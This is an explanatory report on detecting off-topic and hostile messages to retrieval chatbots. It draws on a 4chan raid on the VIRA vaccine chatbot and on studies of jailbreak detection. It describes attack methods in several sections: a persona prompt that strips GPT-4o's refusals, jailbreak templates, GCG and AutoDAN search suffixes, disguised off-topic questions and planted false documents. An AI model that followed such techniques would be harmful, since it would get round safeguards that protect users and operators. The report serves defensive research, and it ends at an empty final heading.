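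The raiders could have done more damage to VIRA's logs. According to the International Vaccine Access Center's *Vaccine Information Resource Assistant (VIRA) Conversation Corpus*, a data sheet for researchers, the team designed the system to keep learning from new conversations. Staff monitored incoming messages for concerns to add to the list, and they used visitors' menu choices to find the classifiers' mistakes. A flood of insincere messages could have distorted both. Because experts controlled the replies, this would probably have wasted staff time rather than produced bad answers. Gretz and colleagues report neither.

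Gretz and colleagues tied each intent to prepared replies to keep the information accurate. They caution that anyone using their data to build a chatbot that generates text should consider the consequences of showing people such text.

Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) built a generative chatbot of this kind for their research paper *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks*, an earlier version of *Knowing When Not to Answer*. For each user question, GPT-4o wrote an answer from the replies stored with the most similar questions in VIRA's material.

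They also weakened GPT-4o's safeguards to get as many answers as possible, telling the model to play a character who never refuses a request and cares nothing for safety. The test had 300 questions, half legitimate and half from 4chan, and the model answered 281. A second set of instructions, tried up to ten times, produced answers to another 16.

The 4chan users wrote their messages for a chatbot with fixed replies, and researchers later replayed those messages to a generative one, so the users never attacked a RAG system themselves. The authentic wording is valuable, but the users might have tried other things on a chatbot that composed new replies.

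### Two missing days

Gretz and colleagues released 8,088 dialogues from July 2021 to May 2022, containing 28,202 turns. They left out the dialogues from July 29 and 30, 2021, when VIRA received many toxic messages. They presume these came from people trying to break the system, but do not mention 4chan.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe a 4chan attack on VIRA without giving its date, and note that the default VIRA logs do not include it. This was probably the attack of July 29 and 30, because both descriptions concern hostile messages to VIRA that are missing from the same logs, but the link has not been confirmed. João Sedoc of New York University co-wrote both papers, which may explain how the later team obtained messages that the public corpus lacks.

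The 2021 date for the 4chan raid is based on this inference. The date would be wrong if VIRA was raided a second time and its team removed those messages too without saying so.

Gretz and colleagues disclose in their paper that two days are missing from the released logs, but the data sheet does not mention this. The International Vaccine Access Center describes the release there as "a dump of all logs" from the period, so a researcher who read only the data sheet would have no reason to suspect a gap.

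### What is lost when attacks are cleaned out

There were good reasons to remove the raid's messages from the corpus. Gretz and colleagues released the corpus to help researchers find new concerns in chat logs, such as the rise in questions about the Omicron variant in December 2021. A burst of insults could have been mistaken for a new concern. Publishing the messages would also have spread any abuse they contained. For similar reasons, Gretz and colleagues masked suspected toxic words in the released dialogues.

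Further cleaning can widen the gap. In *VIRATrustData*, Friedman, Sedoc and colleagues (2022) examined whether VIRA's visitors trusted the vaccines and the chatbot. They labelled 3,025 messages from the public corpus, after excluding every dialogue in which the profanity dictionary had flagged a message. Only 1% of the labelled messages expressed distrust of the chatbot, and the best of their three models found just 31% of those in testing. They attribute the poor result to the small number of examples, but the cleaning may be partly responsible, because people who distrust a chatbot are probably more likely to swear at it.

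The public corpus also gives a misleading picture of how abuse arrives. Gretz and colleagues split each month's messages into two equal halves and removed profanity, greetings and other small talk from one of them. Over ten months, the filtered halves contain 8,444 messages and the unfiltered halves 9,117, so profanity and small talk together made up only about 7% of the messages. An operator planning a defence from these figures would expect a low, steady level of abuse, but VIRA had faced a burst so intense that its developers discarded two whole days of messages.

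A full log would also show, in order, what raiders typed after receiving a stock reply, and whether they gave up, repeated themselves or found wording that got past the profanity dictionary. Such evidence of how real attackers adapt is rare. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues recovered some of the raiders' wording, but they tested each message on its own, so their results cannot show any adaptation.

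The team could have kept the data from those two days in a separate, clearly labelled file. Researchers already have to request access to the corpus, so the team could have restricted the offensive material to those who needed it.

### Why some of the raiders' messages were answerable

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues labelled 201 of the 4chan messages by hand as in-domain or out-of-domain. One detector found no similar training question for any of them, so it rejected all 201 and was right 76.6% of the time. That means 154 messages were out-of-domain and 47, or 23%, were questions or claims that the knowledge base could answer.

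Whether a message is in-domain depends on its content and not on the sender's motive, so even messages sent in a raid can be in-domain. VIRA's developers had collected the public's doubts about vaccines, including far-fetched ones, from Twitter, public forums and web pages. The list of intents covers fears that the vaccine contains a microchip or changes a person's DNA, distrust of the government and the manufacturers, and the claim that COVID-19 is less dangerous than people say. A raider who typed one of these as a provocation would have raised a concern for which experts had already prepared a reply.

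Sincere visitors often wrote in much the same way as the 4chan users. In the sample that Friedman and colleagues labelled, 25% of messages expressed distrust of the vaccines or the institutions behind them. One visitor called the vaccine a tool for government control, and another asked who was paying the chatbot. Nobody could reliably tell from the text alone whether such a message came from a worried person or a 4chan user. It makes sense to answer both, since a short paragraph of public health advice is useful to a worried person and harmless if it goes to a 4chan user.

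The hand labels also suggest that the study mislabelled some messages elsewhere. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues generally treat malicious messages as a type of out-of-domain message, and outside the 201-message sample they counted 4chan messages as out-of-domain, including the 150 they used to test the complete chatbot. If 23% of those were also answerable, the test would have penalised a detector for correctly letting about 35 messages through.

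The 23% figure is approximate. An insult that contains a real question could reasonably go in either category, and changing ten of the 201 labels would move the share by five percentage points. The figure also depends on VIRA's knowledge base, which kept growing after the raid. VIRA may therefore have had no reply in July 2021 to some messages that the researchers later counted as answerable.

### How GPT-4o imitated the raid

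To simulate an attack, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave GPT-4o legitimate COVID-19 questions and the chatbot's replies. They asked it to write out-of-domain queries that could lead a less robust chatbot to give a wrong or harmful answer. They also asked it to make the queries as harmful as possible and to include some toxic messages unrelated to COVID-19.

GPT-4o's first queries were too long, so the researchers wrote a second version of the prompt. It had two extra sentences, asking for concise questions and more statements, to bring the queries closer to the style of the 4chan messages. The researchers ran both versions repeatedly until they had more unique queries than the 515 legitimate questions in their COVID-19 dataset, ending up with 560.

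The prompt contained no 4chan messages, but the researchers knew what the raid looked like and adjusted their instructions to match it. An operator whose chatbot has never been raided could not do this. Without this knowledge, the simulated attack might have stayed wordier and relied more on questions.

The table paraphrases some of GPT-4o's milder messages and gives the closest concern on VIRA's list.

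| GPT-4o's message | Related concern on VIRA's list |
|---|---|
| Do the vaccines put microchips in people? | Someone will use a microchip to manipulate me |
| How do the vaccines alter DNA and so cause cancer? | The vaccine will change my DNA |
| The vaccines kill more people than COVID-19 does | The vaccines can be worse than the disease |
| Are some religions untrue? | None; unrelated to vaccines |
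| Some cultures are better than others | None; unrelated to vaccines |

GPT-4o was supposed to write queries that the chatbot should not answer, yet the first three messages closely match concerns that VIRA's experts had addressed. The researchers counted all 560 as out-of-domain. The simulated attack therefore probably contains answerable messages too, but we can't know how many without hand labels. A detector trained on these examples would learn to reject a question about microchips that many worried people sincerely ask.

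### How closely the imitation matches

The extra instructions covered only length and the balance between questions and statements, not the misspellings, slang and repeated messages that are common when people type quickly into a chat window. The two sets could therefore be similar in length but still differ in other ways that affect their embeddings.

It is less clear which set is closer in subject to real vaccine questions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers, using no attack messages, to distinguish vaccine questions from questions on other subjects, such as chess, cooking and law. One classifier labelled 40% of GPT-4o's messages as vaccine questions, but only 28% of the 4chan messages. This may be because GPT-4o was working from a list of vaccine questions and the raiders were not. The other trained classifiers also labelled a larger share of GPT-4o's messages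 as vaccine questions. However, four of six simpler rules, which compared each message with the training questions nearest to it, rated the 4chan messages as closer to vaccine questions.

The 4chan and GPT-4o messages differ more clearly in how far they lie from the examples a detector learns from. In one test, the training examples were legitimate vaccine questions and GPT-4o's attacks. The researchers reduced each message's embedding to nine numbers and checked whether each new message had any training example within a set distance. This was true of 79.1% of a mixture of new vaccine questions and new GPT-4o messages, but only 26.5% of the 4chan messages.

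The vaccine questions alone cannot explain this gap. If they made up half of the mixture, as the researchers' balanced design implies, and every one of them had a neighbour, then at least 58% of the new GPT-4o messages must have had one too. GPT-4o's new messages tended to resemble its earlier ones or the legitimate questions, while most of the raiders' messages resembled neither. A detector trained on the imitation would therefore have learned little about most of the messages in the real attack.

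However, many of the 4chan messages did resemble other things people ask. When the training examples included ordinary questions on many other subjects as well as vaccine questions, and the researchers allowed a somewhat greater distance, 81.7% of the 4chan messages had a neighbour among the examples, compared with 73.9% of GPT-4o's messages.

A test that uses simulated attacks will overstate a detector's performance if those attacks are easier than real ones to distinguish from legitimate questions. Every detector that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared on both attacks scored lower on the 201 real messages than on the simulated test. The difference in writing style may not be the only cause, because the real sample included 47 hostile-looking messages that a good detector should have let through, and no messages in the simulated attack had that label.

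## How can a simple detector tell which questions to refuse?

The simplest out-of-domain detectors compare a new question with earlier ones already labelled as in-domain or out-of-domain. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built several, for the vaccine material and 15 other subjects. Each detector reduces the question's embedding to a short list of numbers and then applies a decision rule. The choice of rule matters most for messages that resemble none of the labelled examples, which included most of the 4chan messages.

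### Shrinking the embedding

The researchers' embedding model produces 768 numbers per text. To reduce them, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising data. If every document is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, PCA finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Each is a vector p that satisfies

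C p = λ p

Here C is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of the 768 numbers varies together, and λ is the variance, or spread, of the documents along p.

The researchers kept the 200 components with the most variance, because adding more did not improve accuracy. They then narrowed these down in one of two ways. One was simply to keep the components at the top of the list. But documents can vary widely in ways that have nothing to do with whether the chatbot can answer a question, such as how formal they are. The other way therefore uses the labelled questions and a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce:

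t = (mean_in − mean_out) / √(s²_in/n_in + s²_out/n_out)

For each component, the formula uses the average positions of the in-domain and out-of-domain questions, their standard deviations s and their numbers n. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. On one component, the averages are 0.40 and 0.38 and both standard deviations are 0.20, so t is 0.7. On another, the averages are 0.10 and 0.02 and both standard deviations are 0.05, so t is 11.3. The second component separates the two kinds of question far better, even though the first has more spread.

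The two methods select quite different components. For one detector meant to distinguish vaccine questions from those on other subjects, the t-test selected 15 components, only four of which were among the 15 with the most variance. The component it ranked first was 18th by variance.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that the chosen components are also easy to interpret. They read the questions that scored highest on each component, named the common theme and had GPT-4o confirm it. The top questions for the third component fit its apparent theme, which is who can safely have the vaccine. The label for the 180th, "Systemic Distrust & Irrelevant Queries", is less convincing because its examples include a question about having the vaccine with fibromyalgia. An operator might use the components to investigate a mistake, but some may lack a clear meaning.

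The last step is to project the question onto the chosen components, which form the rows of a matrix P:

e′ = e Pᵀ

Each number in e′ is the dot product of the question's embedding e with one component. If e is (0.50, 0.25, 0.30) and the components are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then e′ is (0.50, 0.30).

### Counting neighbours

The ball rule uses the labelled questions inside a ball of radius r around the new question. The chatbot answers if most of them are in-domain, and refuses if most are out-of-domain or the ball is empty.

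Suppose that the clinic from the first section has five labelled questions, each reduced to two invented numbers:

| Labelled question | Label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| When can I have my second dose? | In-domain | (0.52, 0.31) |
| Is a sore arm normal after the first dose? | In-domain | (0.58, 0.36) |
| When does the clinic open on weekdays? | In-domain | (0.50, 0.48) |
| How long should I leave dough between kneadings? | Out-of-domain | (0.38, 0.21) |
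| Who won the 1966 World Cup? | Out-of-domain | (0.10, 0.00) |

The three visitors' questions land at (0.50, 0.30) for the timing of the second dose, (0.55, 0.33) for antibiotics and (0.12, 0.01) for the 1998 World Cup. The distance from the timing question to the sore-arm question is √(0.08² + 0.06²), or 0.10. Working out the other distances in the same way gives these votes:

| Radius | Timing | Antibiotics | World Cup |
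|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 in, 1 out: answer | 3 in, 0 out: answer | 0 in, 1 out: refuse |
| 0.05 | 1 in, 0 out: answer | 2 in, 0 out: answer | 0 in, 1 out: refuse |
| 0.01 | Empty: refuse | Empty: refuse | Empty: refuse |

The two larger balls give the right result for the timing and football questions but let the antibiotics question through, because it lies close to other questions about doses. With the smallest ball, the detector refuses the antibiotics question, but it also refuses the timing question, which the clinic's documents answer. At that radius, a visitor gets an answer only by typing something almost identical to a labelled question.

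This happened in the real experiment too. When the out-of-domain examples were questions on other subjects, the best ball had a radius of 0.22 in 15 dimensions, and 99.0% of the test questions had at least one neighbour. When GPT-4o's simulated attacks replaced those examples, the best radius fell to 0.01 in five dimensions. Only 43.7% of the test questions then had a neighbour, yet accuracy was 93.7%.

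Those two figures are consistent. If half the test questions were about vaccines, as the balanced design implies, a detector that accepted 43.7% of the test, all of it vaccine questions, and refused everything else would score 43.7 + 50 = 93.7%. It would have refused about one vaccine question in eight and accepted the rest because nearly identical questions were in its training data. A different embedding model, ModernBERT, gave almost the same figures, so the near-duplicates were probably in the data and not a side effect of the projection.

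Real visitors use their own words, so to test the complete chatbot, the researchers had GPT-4o reword 150 vaccine questions to share as few words as possible with the originals. The ball rule refused 77 of the reworded questions.

The ball has two variants. The cube rule uses a cube with sides of length r, so a labelled question counts only if it is within r/2 of the new one in every dimension. In the clinic example, a square with sides of 0.20 around the timing question contains only the second-dose and sore-arm questions. The rectangle rule gives each dimension its own length, which makes the test stricter in some directions than in others. Of the 150 reworded questions, the cube rule refused 86 and the rectangle rule refused 100.

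### Dividing up the whole space

Three other detectors learn a general boundary from the labelled questions. Logistic regression gives each number in e′ a weight and converts the total into a probability that the question is in-domain:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e′ + b)))

With weights w of (10, 10) and an offset b of −6, the timing question gets a probability of 0.88 and the football question 0.01. The antibiotics question gets 0.94, higher than the timing question, even though the clinic can answer only the timing question. The formula measures how typical a question is of the in-domain examples, which is only loosely related to whether a document contains the answer.

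A support vector machine also draws a boundary, but places it to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups. A Gaussian mixture model describes the questions as overlapping bell-shaped clouds and assigns a new question to the cloud that most likely produced it.

Unlike the ball, these three detectors have no rule to refuse a message that is far from every training example. Each detector's boundary divides the whole space, so even such a message falls on one side or the other, sometimes with high confidence. This makes them less likely to refuse a question because of new wording, but more likely to miss an unfamiliar attack. The Gaussian mixture refused only 16 of the 150 reworded questions.

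The researchers also adapted a more complex method based on neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to map all examples of a class to nearly the same point. They sorted the vaccine questions into seven clusters and retrained a small language model, BERT, so that the vectors representing each cluster's questions pointed in roughly the same direction, and those for out-of-domain questions lay at right angles to all seven directions. They set the threshold so that 95% of the in-domain training questions passed, so the method wrongly refuses about one in 20 of them.

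### Comparison with standard methods

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared their detectors with four established methods, none of which reduces the embedding first:

- Mahalanobis distance measures how far a question is from the centre of the familiar ones, and gives more weight to directions in which familiar questions hardly vary. For a centre μ, it is √((e − μ) C⁻¹ (e − μ)ᵀ), where C is now the covariance matrix of the familiar questions.
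- The nearest-neighbours method uses a fixed number of the closest labelled questions, however far away they are.
- ViM combines a classifier's output with a measure of how much of the embedding lies outside the main directions of the familiar data.
- ODIN uses a classifier's confidence after slightly altering the input and softening the output, which tends to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

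The table gives average accuracy across the 16 subjects. For the first six methods, a t-test chose the components.

| Method | Numbers per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 5 | 82.4% |
| Cube | 15 | 90.0% |
| Ball | 13 | 90.1% |
| Gaussian mixture | 65 | 93.7% |
| Logistic regression | 125 | 95.1% |
| Support vector machine | 136 | 95.4% |
| ViM | 768 | 85.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 768 | 93.0% |
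| Nearest neighbours | 768 | 95.2% |
| ODIN | 768 | 95.7% |

PCA therefore makes the detectors more compact but not more accurate. The saving is small in practice, because comparing a question with 1,000 full-length stored embeddings takes fewer than a million multiplications, which is trivial for a modern computer. An operator could reasonably start with nearest neighbours, which needs no training. The out-of-domain questions in this comparison came from subjects such as chess and cooking, so the scores do not show how well the detectors handle attacks.

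### What a decision costs

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report that their detectors are much cheaper and faster than using GPT-4o as the detector. After a question is embedded, a neighbour rule only has to compare a few numbers with those of the labelled questions. A chatbot already embeds each question for its search, but the researchers used a different embedding model for the detector, so their system would have to embed each question twice. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, ran two small filters on a modest graphics card and measured 27 and 31 milliseconds per decision, a delay that visitors would not notice.

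GPT-4o is an old model, and language-model judges have become so much cheaper that cost is no longer a strong argument against using one on a small website. The researchers' best prompt contained all the vaccine questions and simulated attacks, roughly 1,000 examples. The estimates here assume that this comes to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and that the judge writes a 100-token explanation for each decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so 1,000 decisions would cost about $66, or about $8.40 if the unchanging part of the prompt is cached (stored for reuse). *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the prices of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna after a cut in July 2026. With Luna, 1,000 decisions would cost about $3.30, or 44 cents with caching.

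Speed is still a concern. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the usual price and commits to more than 80 tokens per second. At that rate, a 100-token explanation could take up to 1.25 seconds, plus the time to process the prompt. A one-word verdict would be quicker. Repeating the judgement adds cost for little benefit. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues ran their GPT-4o prompt five times and took a majority vote, they classified one more question correctly out of 300.

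An operator can also combine the two, using a simple detector for the clear cases and a language model for the doubtful ones. Chua and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, and *RAGScope* (2026) applies the idea to unsupported answers, with a score that is computed in milliseconds, before any stronger judge is used. This works only if the simple detector is usually unsure when it is wrong. The antibiotics question, with its probability of 0.94, would never reach the language model.

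### Leaving the decision to the chatbot

Many operators have no separate detector and just tell the chatbot's model which subjects to cover. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 specialised assistants, such as one for bank customers, and gave the assistants both questions they should answer and unrelated exam questions. They also had a language model disguise each exam question as part of the assistant's job. The table gives the English results for some of the models.

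| Model | Answered in-domain questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 were already good at recognising plainly unrelated questions, so an operator who uses a strong model may gain little from a separate detector for them. The test is weaker evidence about questions that fall just outside an assistant's subject, because exam questions are far from what most assistants cover.

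The disguised questions would probably be harder for an embedding-based detector to catch, too. Lei and colleagues plotted the embeddings for one assistant and found that disguising the exam questions moved their centre towards the in-domain questions.

One fix is to add a sentence after the visitor's message, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the operator's instructions. This raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, with almost no loss in ordinary answers. But it cut the share of in-domain questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered from 96.7% to 56.6%, so an operator would need to test such a fix on the particular model.

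A separate detector that checks each message on its own has an advantage in long conversations, because earlier messages can't affect its decisions. Llama, set up as a human-resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered one disguised question. However, the detector lacks the context to interpret a follow-up such as "And for children?", which could belong to almost any subject.

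### Filters trained without real attacks

Detectors that need labelled examples are hard to train before a chatbot launches, because there is no record of what visitors ask. Chua and colleagues, two of whom work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), had GPT-4o write the examples. They described what counts as off-topic, including awkward cases such as very short messages, and the model produced more than two million pairs, each containing an operator's instructions and a visitor's message. They used about 17,000 pairs for most of their experiments.

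Their filters take both the chatbot's instructions and the user's message as input, so one filter can serve many chatbots without retraining. But the instructions describe a chatbot's intended subject, not what its documents contain, so a question can be on-topic and still out-of-domain, as the antibiotics question is for a vaccination clinic.

Chua and colleagues scored the filters with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are off-topic) and recall (the share of off-topic messages that the filter flags):

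F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two filters scored 0.97 and 0.99 on held-out messages written by GPT-4o. A simple threshold on cosine similarity scored 0.59 because it caught only 42% of the off-topic messages. GPT-4o mini scored 0.97 without training for the task, so the main gain from a trained filter was speed. The filters also did well on messages written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models.

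On JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, the filters' F1 fell to 0.72 and 0.83. The test's design may have caused some of this drop. The researchers paired each request with randomly chosen instructions, so most of the harmless requests must have been off-topic too. If the test counted those requests as acceptable, a filter that correctly flagged them would have scored lower. GovTech has used its off-topic filters internally since September 2024. The researchers recommend retraining the filters on real messages once a chatbot is in use.

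In a more demanding test from the bank JPMorgan Chase, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026, *Fence*) built a filter to catch off-topic questions to a customer chatbot about managing cash. They started with 250 harmless questions from real users and had a language model write 250 off-topic ones. A second model tried to distinguish the invented questions from the real ones and explained its reasoning, and a third used these explanations to improve the instructions for writing more. They then trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model, on the resulting data and tested it on 200 real questions, 46 of them off-topic.

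| Detector | Accuracy | Average F1 of the two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained on the refined data | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Gemma, trained on data written in one pass | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2, with instructions only | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.77 | 0.44 |

A filter that accepted every question would have an accuracy of 154/200, or 0.77, and an average F1 of 0.44. The untrained model has the same scores, so it probably accepted every question. None of the other filters beat that accuracy, and only the one with the refined data clearly beat the F1. The refinement helped, but the result on real questions is still far below the 0.97 to 0.99 that Chua and colleagues found on invented ones. The chatbots and training methods also differ, so the switch to real questions can explain only part of that gap. The same method worked much better for detecting prompt injection, with an average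 F1 of 0.92, perhaps because injected commands vary less between chatbots than off-topic questions do.

Detectors for a related task have had similar trouble. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) tested lightweight classifiers that decide, before any search, whether a question needs extra help from a language model. They all did worse on real users' questions.

Some operators use no training data. The chatbot in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) refuses any question whose average cosine similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3. After the model has written an answer, the chatbot applies a second check with a threshold of 0.5. With the invented scores from the first section, the football question would average 0.07 and fail the first check, while the antibiotics question would average 0.50 and pass.

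### Attacks that the detector can't stop

Harmful questions that the documents can answer, such as the request for the duty nurse's number, remain a job for the policy filter.

The detector also cannot catch poisoned documents, because its decision depends on the question's embedding, which stays the same whatever the search retrieves. If an attacker plants a passage saying that there is no waiting period between doses, a patient who asks about the waiting period is still asking an ordinary in-domain question. The detector should accept it, and the chatbot may then repeat the false answer. If the operator later recomputes the principal components from the poisoned documents, the planted text could shift those components slightly.

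## Do attacks written by language models resemble attacks by people?

Attacks written by language models differ enough from people's attacks that a detector trained on one kind can miss most of the other. Detectors are least reliable on attacks unlike those in their training data, whether a person or a program wrote them. Real attacks aren't necessarily harder to catch, since many are crude and automated search can produce strange text that no person would type.

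### How researchers simulate attacks

The simplest way to simulate an attack is to ask a language model for hostile messages, as researchers did with GPT-4o to imitate the 4chan raid. The prompt sets the topic and sometimes the length, and the rest depends on the model's habits. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which models playing ordinary users wrote predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Neither paper is about attackers, but a model playing an attacker probably keeps some of the same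 habits.

A second method starts from existing examples. Researchers can insert a harmful request into a fixed template, such as a story in which the chatbot has no rules, or have a model rewrite the request. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected tactics from real users' attempts and had a model rewrite plain harmful requests using randomly chosen tactics. According to *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the resulting collection has more than 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics, but the method combines them without learning which combinations work. The choice of starting examples also limits the range of subjects. *AutoRed* (2025) plotted attacks from several such methods and found that they stayed close in meaning to their starting examples. It instead gives the model descriptions of different people and lets it write freely.

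A third method is search, in which a program keeps revising its best attempts using a scoring model's ratings. Some programs have a language model do the rewriting. Others, such as GCG, use the target's internal calculations to choose a string of characters, often gibberish, to add to a request. Search optimises whatever the score rewards, and *RainbowPlus* (2025) notes that many methods improve either success or variety at the expense of the other. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes an extreme example in which a published set of attacks repeated the same request with different endings. The researchers had to rebuild the set with 850 different requests before they could test detectors on it properly.

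| Method | What tends to stay the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for attacks | Fluent, tidy style; topic and length set by the prompt | The individual requests |
| Filling a template | The text around the request | The request |
| Rewriting examples | The subjects and aims of the examples | Phrasing and tactics |
| Search guided by a score | The goal, and sometimes the request | Wording, which may stop making sense |

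Most of these methods produce single messages, whereas a person can keep talking to a chatbot and change approach. Models can now do this too, as Claude did when it questioned the medical chatbot over several messages, but many published collections of attacks were made before models could.

### What people type

Two collections from 2023 provided much of the early evidence about real attacks. *Do Anything Now* (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on websites and forums between December 2022 and December 2023. The people who shared them had labelled 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety rules. People tend to share prompts that are reusable and seem to work, so this collection probably makes attackers look more skilled than they are.

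Chat logs avoid that problem. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages that visitors typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. They judged 7.1% of the messages toxic. Jailbreaks, which they counted as toxic, made up 1.75% of all messages, so about three-quarters of the toxic messages involved no attempt to trick the chatbot.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, gathered more than two million conversations and analysed about 104,000 of them for features such as length, readability and range of vocabulary. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, with negligible differences in 33 of 36 comparisons. The researchers conclude that attackers are limited to a modest level of sophistication.

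Their method can't fully support this conclusion. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, so they counted mere insults as attempts and polite, clever attacks as ordinary conversation. The study is good evidence that abusive messages are simple, but it provides little evidence of how many clever attacks there are.

### When the source of the attacks changes

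Lin and colleagues trained the same small model on different collections of toxic text and tested each version on real messages to Vicuna. F1 combines precision and recall in detecting toxic messages.

| Training data | F1 | Share of jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Other messages to Vicuna | 0.72 | 83.5% |
| ConvAbuse, abuse directed at chatbots | 0.52 | 32.3% |
| ToxiGen, hateful text written by a language model | 0.31 | 80.0% |
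| Six other collections combined | 0.43 | 5.1% |

Training data was not useful just because people had written it. The combined collections included a great deal of text by people, but the detector trained on them missed almost every jailbreak. Training a detector on model-written data helped it catch jailbreaks, but only about one in five of its alarms was correct. Training on messages to the same chatbot worked best, perhaps because people write to a chatbot differently from how they post on social media.

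In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite change, from human attacks to automated ones. They took jailbreak templates that people had shared online, added harmful requests where these were missing, and mixed the resulting 3,900 attacks with 19,650 harmless messages from real users. Their detector, which retrained itself every week on its own decisions, caught 99.7% of the attacks and flagged 0.1% of the harmless messages.

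The researchers then gave the detector attacks from two search programs. It had handled human-written jailbreaks almost perfectly, but it caught only 9% of the 1,600 attacks from AutoDAN and 12% of the 1,200 from GCG. About three-quarters of the attacks from the two programs drew harmful replies from the model.

Piet and colleagues had more success with a method that does not depend on how an attack looks. It separates the suspected trick from the request, attaches the trick to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It caught 40% of AutoDAN's attacks and 59% of GCG's. On the human attacks it was weaker than their other approach, catching 81.5% while flagging 1% of the harmless messages.

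A detector's accuracy can depend on when an attack was written as well as who wrote it. When Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and never updated it, the share of human attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

### Why benchmark scores are too high

Many detectors have near-perfect published scores because their developers train and test them on different parts of the same collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures the effect of this practice using 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a Llama model and evaluated it by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text.

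With all the collections represented in training, the AUC was 0.996. Fomin then repeatedly left one whole collection out of training and tested the classifier on it, which reduced the AUC to 0.912. The drop varied greatly between collections:

| Collection | Accuracy when training included it | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
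| Jayavibhav, jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| SafeGuard, attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron, ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The classifier probably learned to recognise the collections as well as the attacks. A separate classifier correctly identified a text's collection 96.6% of the time. Several collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising the collection is enough to give the right answer for those texts. An operator whose text differs from the training collections could therefore see more false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the Enron emails when it had trained on similar emails, and about 17% when it had not.

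Fomin did not sort the collections by who wrote the attacks, but some of the results bear on whether human attacks are harder to detect. When tested on collections left out of its training, the classifier caught 79.4% of the attacks in Mosscap, a password game, and 71.4% of those in LLMail, a competition to attack an email assistant. On two artificial collections assembled by researchers, its accuracy was 98.9% for InjecAgent and 63.1% for BIPIA. The competitors' attacks were therefore harder to detect than those in InjecAgent but easier than those in BIPIA. The results also depend on the detector, since a classifier built in the same way on a small Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

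In one test, real attacks appear to have been easier for safety filters to detect than prompts devised for the study. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on public collections of prompts and on 145 new ones. The public prompts included 500 jailbreaks that people had shared in 2022 and 2023. The filter with the highest overall accuracy, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. Young suspects that the filters' developers had trained them on the public prompts.

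The two sets also contained different shares of harmless prompts, about 40% in the public set and 7% in the new one, but this difference can account for only about five of the 57 percentage points of the drop. If Qwen3Guard let through all the harmless public prompts, it must have caught about 85% of the public attacks. At those rates, it would have scored about 86% on the new set.

### Are people or programs better attackers?

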